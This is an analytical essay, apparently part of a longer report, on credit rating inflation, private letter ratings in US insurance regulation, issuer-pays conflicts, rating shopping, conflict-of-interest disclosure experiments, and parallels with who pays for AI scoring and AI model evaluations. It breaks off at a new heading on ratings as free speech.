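When an insurer buys a bond that an approved agency has rated, the NAIC normally does no analysis of its own. It translates the grade into an NAIC designation, a process it calls "filing exemption" because the insurer need not file the bond for review. Each designation has a risk factor, and the insurer multiplies that factor by the value at which it carries the bond:

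capital charge = carrying value × risk factor

The insurer's total requirement combines these charges with those for other risks, with some reduction for diversification. According to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), publicly rated bonds that pass through this system make up about 84% of life insurers' bonds by value, and bonds with unpublished ratings make up about another 9%.

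Until 2021 there were six designations, and Becker and Ivashina had shown how insurers favoured the riskier bonds within each. The NAIC then split them into 20, roughly one for each notch. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade body, and the NAIC had commissioned the new factors from Moody's Analytics, a sister company of the rating agency. The table applies the old and new factors to a bond worth $100 million. (The old ones are higher than the charges in Becker and Ivashina's study, which come from an earlier schedule and are after tax.)

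| Rating | Charge before the change | Charge after the change |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

An insurer that had bought many A- bonds because they required no more capital than AAA bonds now had to hold more than twice as much capital against them. Insurers held enough of these bonds that S&P Global expected the industry's total capital charge for bonds to rise from $8.8 billion to $15.8 billion.

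The reform made the charge follow the rating much more closely, which made each notch worth more. An insurer facing a higher charge could sell its riskier bonds and accept lower income, or look for better ratings on bonds of the same risk.

### Ratings that only the parties can see

A private letter rating is one that the agency gives to the parties to a deal and does not publish. Insurers often want one for private credit, meaning loans that investors make to companies outside the banks and the public bond market. They say the borrower wants to keep its finances confidential. This reason has some merit, because a bond with three or four holders has little need for a public rating. The NAIC gives private ratings the same weight as public ones for capital purposes. The most active agencies in this business are smaller ones, chiefly KBRA, Egan-Jones and Morningstar DBRS, the successor to the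 Canadian agency that the SEC recognised in 2003.

*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, puts life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds at $478 billion in 2025. That is ten times the 2018 level and about 8% of the assets in their general accounts, which back ordinary policies.

Drexler and Polacek first tested whether investors regard a private BBB as equal to a public one. They took some 57,000 bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025 and measured each bond's spread, the extra yield it pays over a US government bond of similar maturity. Privately rated bonds paid 126 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating bought in the same quarter, after adjusting for features such as maturity, seniority and size. Among public ratings, the gap between A- and BBB- was 120 basis points, so investors were treating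 private ratings as about three notches too high.

A high spread does not necessarily mean a high risk of default, because investors also demand more yield on bonds that are hard to sell, and ratings are not meant to measure how easily a bond can be sold. Drexler and Polacek therefore looked at later defaults, counting a bond as defaulted once an insurer placed it in the NAIC's lowest category. For a given rating, privately rated bonds had a default rate about 0.5 percentage points higher, equivalent to roughly one notch of rating inflation. Among bonds rated around BBB+ or better, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, and among lower-rated bonds there was none. (The paper calls the higher group investment grade, though its cutoff is slightly above that.) The estimates rest on only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds, and the half-point difference for the whole sample is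 of borderline statistical significance.

The study measured the cost of poor liquidity by examining insurers' sales of bonds before maturity. For a sale of a given size, the price fell further if the bond was privately rated than if it was publicly rated. If insurers sold a whole issue, the combined penalty was about 47 basis points larger for a privately rated one. One notch of extra default risk, from BBB to BBB-, corresponded to 57 basis points. These two figures account for most of the 126-basis-point spread. Treating the whole spread as evidence of inflated ratings would therefore considerably exaggerate the inflation, although part of the illiquidity may come from buyers' distrust of ratings they can't see.

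When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same spread instead of the same rating, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. The insurers had been paid for the extra risk, so the bonds' prices reflected it, but the capital rule treated the private ratings as accurate.

If insurers use private ratings only to protect borrowers' secrets, the 2021 reform should not have affected how much they use them. To work out which insurers stood to lose from the reform, Drexler and Polacek applied the new factors to each insurer's holdings at the end of 2017, when the NAIC had already disclosed the plan for 20 categories. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, those that stood to lose more had moved further into privately rated bonds as early as 2018. The effect peaked in 2021 and disappeared by 2025.

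Gschossmann and colleagues also found evidence that private ratings are inflated. They compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter and found that the capital factor on the privately rated one was about 1.9 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the terms of the bonds. When a bond moved from a public rating to a private one, its capital charge fell. This is stronger evidence of inflation than a comparison across companies, because the borrower is the same. Privately rated bonds also paid about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating.

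Gschossmann and colleagues also find that the insurers the reform hit hardest bought more privately rated bonds, especially those with little capital to spare. These insurers did not buy more privately placed bonds with public ratings, so they seem to have wanted the private rating, not just the illiquid investment. The reform made the hardest-hit insurers' portfolios look safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated ratings. They estimate that by the end of 2024 the reform had created $33.3 billion of additional demand for privately placed, privately rated debt.

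The two studies disagree about timing. Gschossmann and colleagues find that the shift begins around the reform and is still growing at the end of 2024, whereas Drexler and Polacek find that it starts three years earlier and fades. The studies measure exposure differently, and insurers may have known roughly how the new system would work long before Moody's Analytics supplied the numbers. Both find an effect in the same direction, but they use the same insurers' filings, so they are not fully independent.

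### The agencies' reply, and a finding the regulators withdrew

A third study, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, drew the most attention. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public grade, a gap equivalent to two or three rating notches. Loss rates were below 1%, but the years studied were fairly benign. If private ratings matched the assets' performance, insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital.

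In KBRA's reply, published within weeks, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that the study counts impairments rather than defaults. Impairments are the write-downs that insurers record when they no longer expect to recover a bond's full cost, and a write-down of one dollar counts the same as one of millions. Li, Oh and Ricciardi infer the gap in notches from these write-downs, then apply a two-notch cut to every privately rated bond, although their strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, which KBRA puts at about 10% of the total. Their data also do not show which agency rated which bond, so they judge careful and lax agencies alike. Finally, KBRA argues that the sum is small, using a figure of $4 billion, about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

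KBRA earns fees from these ratings, but several of its points are fair. Its objection about impairments matters less now that Drexler and Polacek have found a gap in defaults as well. Its objection about extrapolation is harder to settle, because Li, Oh and Ricciardi find the problem mostly in speculative-grade bonds, while Drexler and Polacek find it only among the better-rated ones. With so few defaults, either finding could be wrong.

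The industry-wide figure is less reassuring than Cox and colleagues suggest, because privately rated bonds are concentrated in some insurers. Gschossmann and colleagues count six insurers that held more than half of their bonds, by face value, with private ratings at the end of 2024. An average across hundreds of companies is a poor guide to the position of those six insurers' policyholders. KBRA's reply ends with its usual disclaimer that its ratings are opinions, but it does not suggest that regulators should give those ratings less weight in the capital rule.

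The regulators had earlier produced evidence of their own, a June 2024 NAIC report on 109 securities that its staff had assessed and that later received a private rating. The private ratings were on average three notches higher than the staff's assessments, according to The Royal Gazette. The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025 for "further editorial work" after the industry complained, and a year later it had not published a new version.

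The comparison was useful because two assessors had looked at the same securities, but the sample of 109 was small and probably unrepresentative. An insurer that is satisfied with the NAIC's designation has little reason to pay for a private rating, so the sample is likely to include many cases in which the insurer expected a better rating elsewhere. The average difference of three notches is therefore a poor estimate for private ratings in general, though it does show how much an insurer could gain by going to another assessor.

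### The power to challenge a rating

The NAIC has since given its staff a way to question individual ratings. The process works as follows.

1. A regulator or a member of the Securities Valuation Office, the NAIC's team of credit analysts, identifies a bond whose rating looks like an unreasonable measure of its risk.
2. A committee of the office's analysts considers the case. If it agrees, it places the bond under review and asks the insurers that hold it for information. They have 45 days to answer and may get another 45.
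3. The office analyses the bond in full and discusses it with the insurer, which can bring in the borrower or the rating agency.
4. The committee decides on its own designation. It can go further only if the rating differs from this by at least three notches.
5. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes. If it agrees with the committee, the NAIC stops using the rating. It then uses another approved agency's rating if there is one, and its own designation if not.

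The insurer can appeal, and in a later year it can ask for the rating to be reinstated. The NAIC will publish an anonymised summary of each removal. Its staff expect to remove ratings rarely, in "the most egregious circumstances".

The three-notch threshold keeps regulators out of ordinary disagreements, since competent analysts may well differ by a notch or two. It also prevents them from challenging most of the inflation that the studies describe. Suppose a private agency rates a $100 million bond BBB and the NAIC's analysts would rate it BB+. The insurer holds about $1.5 million of capital instead of $3.15 million, but the rating stands because the difference is only two notches. An insurer could hold an entire portfolio of such bonds without any successful challenge. The procedure is better suited to catching an isolated bad rating than a general tendency to rate generously.

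An NAIC committee voted for this power in August 2024, and the full NAIC adopted it on 19 November 2024, with a planned start of 1 January 2026. Drexler and Polacek give that planned date as the actual start. But the necessary changes to the NAIC's computer systems took longer than expected, and the responsible regulator announced that the process was working only on 8 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026).

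Drexler and Polacek suggest that exposed insurers stopped favouring private ratings by 2025 partly because regulators could contest them, but regulators did not yet have that power. Insurers may have acted in anticipation of it, though the paper's other explanation is more convincing. Since 2022 the NAIC has required a written report of the agency's reasoning for each private rating, and it began enforcing this at the end of 2024. A bond without the report can end up with a designation equivalent to CCC, which carries a capital charge of 23.8%.

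### "Informed reliance" and who pays for it

The NAIC describes its new approach as a move from "blind reliance" on ratings to "informed reliance". Besides challenging individual ratings, it plans to examine the agencies themselves. At present, an SEC-registered agency doesn't have to meet any further standard for the NAIC to accept its ratings. Under a draft framework that the accounting firm PwC helped to write, staff would test whether bonds with the same designation perform alike regardless of which agency rated them. Where they don't, staff would review samples of individual ratings. Existing agencies would have provisional approval for 36 months. Serious sanctions, such as no longer accepting an agency's ratings, would need approval from the NAIC's senior committees.

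The August minutes of the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026) record the agencies' objections. S&P warned that if regulators penalise an agency for disagreeing with others, the agencies will move towards the same view and make the same mistakes. Fitch wanted the NAIC to compare each agency's ratings with that agency's own record of defaults, as European and British bank supervisors do. That would protect independent opinions, but it works badly for private ratings, which are recent and have produced few defaults. Moody's, which does little private rating business, argued by contrast that a tolerance of three notches was too wide and would encourage rating shopping, the practice of choosing the most favourable of several agencies.

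The Pinpoint Policy Institute, a lobby group, objected that the law that stops the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings also applies to the states. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who chairs the group responsible for the draft, answered that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to rate and only wanted to be a better-educated user of their work. The distinction is reasonable, since any customer may decline to use a supplier. But when the customer regulates the whole industry, its refusal may affect an agency much as a rule would. The working group sent the draft back for revision in August 2026.

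The NAIC's dependence on the agencies became plain that summer. In June an intruder broke into its systems and obtained some of the agencies' data, and several agencies stopped sending their ratings. From 18 June the NAIC could no longer assign designations based on public or private ratings. The feeds were back by 6 August, but the staff expected the backlog to take until the end of the year to clear.

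Replacing the ratings would be expensive, because a capital rule needs some measure of risk and somebody has to produce it. Federal regulators passed most of that work to the banks, brokerages and funds, or adopted formulas that are cheap but crude. After the financial crisis, the NAIC tried paying for the work itself, hiring two asset managers, PIMCO and BlackRock, to estimate losses on mortgage-backed securities. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Replacing Ratings*, found that the accompanying capital rules left insurers with much lower requirements than the old system, so changing the measure also gave the industry a chance to renegotiate how much capital it had to hold.

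In February 2023 regulators decided to do the same for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are securitisations of loans to companies with weak credit. NAIC analysts would model each CLO instead of relying on its ratings. The regulators postponed the start several times. The American Academy of Actuaries studied the model and recommended that the NAIC keep using ratings, with new risk factors and an additional charge for some thin slices. Regulators adopted those factors in the summer of 2026, and the staff proposed to restore the automatic use of ratings for CLOs.

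By contrast, regulators decided that same August to wait before accepting ratings from Pacific Credit Rating, a new agency that had asked the NAIC to accept them. The SEC had registered the agency in January, which was enough under the existing standard, but the NAIC's staff recommended waiting until regulators had settled how to examine an agency for themselves.

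## Does it matter who pays for the score?

For about sixty years, the rating agencies earned their money from investors, who bought the manuals and subscriptions in which the ratings appeared. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, accounted for 99% of the outstanding ratings from the recognised American agencies by 2011.

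When rating agencies sold ratings to subscribers, they suffered from free-riding, because other people could use the ratings without paying. A rating is only a few letters long, so one subscriber could pass it to any number of others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, repeat an economist's observation that the switch away from charging subscribers coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Copiers can't be the whole explanation, because a subscriber could always have read a rating out over the telephone. A subscriber who traded on a rating also moved the bond's price, which everyone could see.

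Bush adds in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that as markets grew larger and more complex, the agencies thought subscriptions could no longer pay for the staff they needed. Companies that hired an agency would also show it unpublished figures, which mattered because ratings made from public information had not outperformed other measures of risk.

S&P disclosed in 2008 that it charged companies up to 4.25 basis points of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee on a $500 million bond would be at most $212,500. The DBRS study suggested that one extra notch from a newly recognised agency could save a borrower about $2 million a year on a bond of that size, so a borrower has far more to gain from a higher rating than from a lower fee. Most investors want the rating to be accurate, but the borrower wants it to be high, and the borrower chooses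 the agency under the issuer-pays model.

### How honest ratings can add up to a biased one

Issuer-pays can do harm even when every agency is unbiased, because rating shopping still produces inflated ratings.

Suppose a borrower asks *n* agencies and publishes the best rating. Each agency is right a third of the time, one notch too harsh a third of the time and one notch too generous a third of the time, and the agencies' errors are independent. The published rating is too generous unless none of the *n* agencies errs upwards, which has a probability of (2/3)ⁿ. It is too harsh only if all of them err downwards, which has a probability of (1/3)ⁿ. The expected error, in notches, is therefore:

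1 − (2/3)ⁿ − (1/3)ⁿ

| Agencies asked | Chance that the published rating is too high | Chance that it is too low | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 0.44 notches |
| 3 | 70% | 4% | 0.67 notches |

A company that deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade, has a one-in-three chance of getting BBB- from a single agency and a 70% chance if it can choose among three. Each agency could truthfully state on its report that the rating is its honest opinion and may contain errors, and an investor who read this would still overrate the bond. An investor who knew that the company had asked three agencies could correct the rating by subtracting two-thirds of a notch, but the published rating doesn't include that information.

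Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that the bias would disappear if borrowers or agencies had to disclose every indicative rating, including the ones the borrower turned down. In the example, the average of all three ratings has an expected error of zero. The same selection may explain why ratings that borrowers pay for tend to be higher than those that agencies issue without being asked, since companies that expect a poor rating don't order one.

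Shopping for ratings has limits. Agencies that use the same data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves the borrower less to choose from. The borrower must also be able to hide the bad ratings. That is hard in the American corporate bond market, because Moody's and S&P publish ratings of practically every public taxable issue whether or not the company pays. It is much easier with securitisations, since an agency can't rate a pool of loans if the seller withholds the data. Private letter ratings also let borrowers hide bad ratings.

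### What happened when S&P changed customers

From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged borrowers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to test the effect of who pays, comparing the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Because both ratings are of the same bond, a change in the economy that affected both agencies would not distort the comparison.

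Before July 1974, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the two no longer differed. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which was associated with a yield roughly 10 basis points lower. That saved the average borrower $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings increased only among bonds with a larger conflict of interest, which they identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Bargaining power explains that pattern more easily than better information does. If paying clients showed S&P their private accounts, it may have found that it had been too hard on some of them. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it isn't obvious why the increases would depend on fees.

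The study measures how high the ratings were, so it can't show how accurate they were. S&P might have been too strict before 1974. Its ratings later matched those of an agency that had the same reason to be generous, so the match is weak evidence of accuracy. Still, this is the cleanest evidence that who pays affects ratings, since the same agency rated the same kind of bond before and after its customers changed.

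### Adjusting the model upwards

A fifth of a category is a small effect, and much larger ones appeared three decades later in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO buys a pool of debts and sells claims on it in slices, or tranches. The AAA slice is the last to absorb losses, and because AAA buyers accept the lowest yield, the sellers want that slice to be as large as possible.

The agency used a model to work out how large the slice could be. The sellers had free copies of the software, so they often knew the likely answer before they asked for a rating. If they and the agency couldn't agree on the assumptions, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

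Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA slice that one leading agency's model allowed with the slice the agency approved for 916 CDOs. A 2009 draft by Griffin and Tang gives the details. The agency approved a larger AAA slice than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and on average the approved slice was 12.1 percentage points larger. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA and the agency added 26.8 points. For the fifth with the largest, the model allowed 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. The adjustments therefore brought very different deals closer to the same large AAA slice.

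An analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager running the pool or an insurer standing behind it. Griffin and Tang tested whether such reasons explained analysts' adjustments to the model's results and found that they accounted for little. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, the opposite of what good judgement would produce. The threshold applied to the model's results was also too loose. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. With the adjustments removed and the threshold corrected, the average AAA slice had only as much protection as a BBB slice.

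Issuers paid for all these ratings, so we can't use them to compare payment models. They do show that people overrode a score in the direction their customers preferred. These corrections made the result worse, although the usual advice about AI scores is to keep a human able to correct the model.

Sellers can shop for the most generous rating, but an agency can also cater to them by raising its own rating to keep the business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found evidence of catering. Agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. If shopping were the whole explanation, slices with one rating should have defaulted more often, since the other agency may have been less generous.

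### Would more competition help?

Politicians and regulators often proposed more competition as a remedy for poor ratings, and Fitch's growth offers a test of this idea. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to see what S&P and Moody's did where Fitch became a serious rival.

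Their ratings went up, and the link between ratings and bond yields weakened. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the calculation, companies rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Rating shopping can't easily explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all the bonds. Becker and Milbourn instead attribute it to weaker reputational incentives, since an agency that loses part of its future profits to a rival has less to gain from protecting its reputation.

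However, Fitch did not choose industries at random, so the result depends on how well a study accounts for Fitch's choices. Becker and Milbourn controlled for fixed differences between industries and checked their results with a forecast of Fitch's share based only on 1995 data. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used their own correction for unobserved industry effects and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings from 2000 to 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did.

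So the harm from competition is uncertain, but little of this evidence suggests that more agencies would produce better ratings. Becker and Milbourn mention that competition does seem to have had good effects among stock analysts. Those analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations, and they soon find out whether they were right, whereas a bond rating may not be fully tested for ten or twenty years.

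### The case for charging borrowers

Sangiorgi and Spatt argue that it would be a mistake to go back to charging investors for ratings, even if charging issuers distorts them. An agency that sells ratings to investors must withhold them from everyone else, and it benefits if bond prices stay uninformative, because investors won't pay for information that prices already reflect. When issuers pay, the agency can publish its ratings to everyone at once, so small investors get the same ratings as large ones and prices reflect the information faster. Opp and colleagues also find that ratings can remain informative when issuers pay, provided that rules don't attach too large a benefit to a high rating.

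Users don't always want accuracy either. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) explains that an insurer can prefer a high rating to a correct one because of its capital charges. An investor who owns a bond gains if its rating rises, and a short seller, who has bet on a fall in price, gains if the rating drops.

The SEC raised this problem in January 2013, when it sanctioned Egan-Jones, the best-known agency paid by investors. The firm had told the SEC that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions in particular securities. But its staff knew some clients' holdings, and at least three times this information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst.

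Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested whether knowing a client's investment position could bias a rating, and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). They asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts and gave them the output of a credit model. Students who were told that an important client owned the company's securities gave higher ratings, and those told that the client had bet against the securities gave lower ones. The bias shrank when the company's other investors were sophisticated, apparently because the students expected more scrutiny. Students with no career at stake are only a rough substitute for professionals, but these students moved away from the model's output towards the client's position even though they had the output in front of them.

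Comparisons of real ratings favour neither borrower-paid nor investor-paid agencies. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared S&P and Fitch, which charge borrowers, with Egan-Jones, which charged investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, goes further and argues that the problem is mostly a lack of skill. New issues of subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P could no longer win fees on new bonds by overrating old ones. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of widely followed indices. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July the UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected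 to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P had 39 of them at investment grade.

Lucas co-wrote some of the UBS research that he uses as the benchmark, though the later defaults support it. His explanation is less certain than his numbers, because an agency has reasons other than new fees to be slow in downgrading, such as reluctance to admit that its original ratings were wrong. Lucas does think payment matters, however. He argues that S&P became poor at analysing credit because, for decades, borrowers' fees and the rules meant it did not need to be good at it.

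Some reformers have therefore tried to change who chooses the agency while still having the borrower pay. Under the Franken Amendment, named after the American senator who proposed it, an independent system would assign an agency to each new securitisation, so the borrower couldn't reward a generous agency with its next deal. Bush notes that the SEC never put such a system in place. The European Union adopted milder rules, which include requiring some borrowers to change agency periodically and requiring two ratings on securitisations. The worked example suggests that the second rule is useful only if investors see both ratings, because otherwise the borrower can hide the worse one.

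### Does it help to admit the conflict?

A cheaper remedy is to tell users who is paying. Moody's standard disclaimer includes a statement that most issuers have agreed to pay for its ratings. In theory, investors who know this can trust the ratings less. Experiments have tested that theory in other settings. The most influential was by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, and Cain describes it fully in a doctoral dissertation.

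The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators saw each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group the advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups they earned more when the estimate was too high, and in one of these the estimators saw this disclosed in large bold type below the suggestion.

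| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the discount was too small. The estimators' average guess in the last column is close to the true value, but individual guesses missed widely in both directions. These estimators made larger errors and earned less, though the drop in pay was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

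Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly distrusted it could end up further from the true value. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had better information, and each kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

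Sah repeated the house experiment and published the results in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure. The people receiving the advice showed little or no sign of discounting it more. When Sah pooled the two studies, disclosure left recipients financially worse off. The effect on advisers is therefore the better-established part of the finding.

Loewenstein and colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that the warning has fulfilled their duty, an effect known as moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

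Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another set of experiments, people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When advisers with a hidden interest recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice, compared with 81% when the advisers disclosed their interest. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less, but they didn't want to deprive the adviser of a reward or seem to accuse the adviser of bias. Sah (2023) reports in *The paradox of disclosure* that compliance was 84% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person and 52% when a third party did.

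This last effect probably doesn't carry over to scores, because people don't worry about offending a credit rating or a piece of software. Moral licensing is more likely to carry over, because people set the thresholds and approve the adjustments, and a contract clause telling customers to make up their own minds could ease the consciences of those people too. This is an extrapolation from students playing for a few dollars, and professionals who face lawsuits or losing clients may behave differently.

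Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, which told them which way to correct. Others read a vaguer warning, closer to a standard advisory label and modelled on the financial industry's disclaimers, that the source may have been trying to influence them one way or another. The suggested figure pulled the answers strongly in its direction, and none of the warnings had a significant effect.

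Disclosure sometimes works. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, with both sources labelled and the bias obvious. They also cite an experiment by Church and Kuang in which disclosure helped when investors could punish biased advisers. According to *Nothing to Declare*, disclosure can help when advisers can avoid the conflict, because having to declare an interest gives them a reason not to acquire one. Sah found that disclosure reduced bias in settings where people expected advisers to put clients first.

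Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In professional life, most bias is subtle and often unconscious, so it is harder to discount. Bias in ratings is hard to discount too, because an investor who knows that issuers pay still doesn't know whether to lower a rating by a fifth of a category, as in the 1970s, or to treat AAA as BBB.

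### Who pays for AI scores?

In most AI scoring of people, the deployer pays for the score. This resembles the investor-pays model in credit ratings, so the person being scored usually can't shop for a better result. Whether the deployer wants an accurate score depends on which errors cost it money.

| Score | Who usually pays | What the payer gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score, lender keeps the loan | The lender | An accurate score |
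| Credit score, lender sells the loan | The lender | A score high enough for the buyer |
| Hiring match score | The employer | Accuracy near the top of the list, and a shorter list |
| Tenant screening score | The landlord, often out of the applicant's fee | A score that leans low |
| Predicted need for care | The health insurer | A low score when the insurer pays for the care |

A lender that keeps its loans has the best incentives of the five. It loses money on borrowers whose scores are too high and loses business on those whose scores are too low, and it learns within a few years which loans went bad. If it plans to sell the loan, its incentives become more like a bond issuer's. The worked example applies here too, now that American mortgage lenders may use VantageScore as well as FICO. A lender that could pick the higher score for each borrower would submit scores that were too high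 on average, even if both models were unbiased. Having two scores improves the information only if the loan's buyer sees both or the lender has to choose one model and keep to it.

Employers want good staff, but they discover only one kind of hiring mistake. They notice a poor recruit within months, but never learn that a candidate the software ranked 300th would have done the job well. A vendor can therefore sell a tool that saves recruiters time and puts acceptable people at the top, without losing customers over the good candidates it wrongly ranks low.

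Landlords face an even more lopsided choice. A year's unpaid rent is expensive, but turning away a reliable tenant costs almost nothing if others are waiting, so a landlord has reason to prefer a score that errs on the harsh side. In the United States, landlords commonly pass on the cost of screening in an application fee, so the applicant pays for the score but has no influence over the choice of vendor or the result. The Franken Amendment would also have kept the payer from choosing the scorer, but here the choice belongs to the landlord, who benefits from harsh scores.

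A health insurer can benefit from a low score in one case and a high score in another. If it uses a model to predict how many days of nursing a patient will need, a low prediction saves it money. In Medicare Advantage, where private companies provide public health cover to older Americans, the government pays an insurer more for members whose risk scores are higher.

Tests of AI models come closer to the issuer-pays arrangement. A developer gains from high ability scores and reassuring safety results. It may commission an outside evaluator, much as a company orders a rating. It may also run several versions of a model through one test and publish the best result, which is rating shopping with a single agency.

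Other evaluators don't depend on developers' fees. The British government funds its AI Security Institute, and METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, relies mainly on donations. Governments and donors have preferences, but they don't gain when a particular model gets a good result. Even so, these evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. The developer decides which version they see, for how long, and whether to invite them again, so it can influence them without paying them.

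One way round this comes from corporate bonds, where Moody's and S&P use published accounts to rate companies that haven't hired them. Similarly, an outside evaluator can buy ordinary access to a released model and test it without asking permission. It can't test a model that the company uses only internally, and its results for a new product arrive after customers have started using the product.

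## Did calling ratings opinions protect the agencies in court?

The more likely investors are to win in court over careless ratings, the more reason an agency has to refuse a client who wants a high rating. For decades, the agencies used the word "opinion" to argue that investors could not win. British judges had already dealt with similar wording in a dispute over a credit reference.

### A reference "without responsibility"

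In August 1958 the advertising agency Hedley Byrne was about to book advertising for a manufacturer called Easipower, and would have to cover the cost, some £8,000 to £9,000, if Easipower failed to pay. It asked its bank to find out whether Easipower was financially sound, and the bank telephoned Easipower's bankers, Heller and Partners. Campbell's *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* reproduces the note Mr Heller dictated about the call. According to the note, the caller wanted the information "in confidence and without responsibility on our part", and Heller replied that Easipower was "considered good for its normal business engagements".

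Easipower was £53,865 overdrawn at the time and survived only because Heller's bank kept lending to it. When Easipower collapsed, the bank, which held security for its loans, recovered everything with interest. Hedley Byrne recovered at most a quarter of its money and sued.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed the law in this case, which was reported in 1964. The judges held that someone who makes a careless statement can owe compensation for a purely financial loss, even without a contract, if he has accepted responsibility towards the person relying on it. Heller's bank still won because it had said that it accepted no responsibility. Lord Devlin reasoned that nobody can be "said voluntarily to be undertaking a responsibility" while declaring that he is not.

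Campbell argues that the trial judge was wrong to find the reference careless. The Lords did not have to decide whether it was, because the disclaimer defeated the claim either way. It also helped Heller that he charged nothing, that he answered as a courtesy between bankers, and that the other bank had asked for the reference on those terms.

### Ratings as free speech

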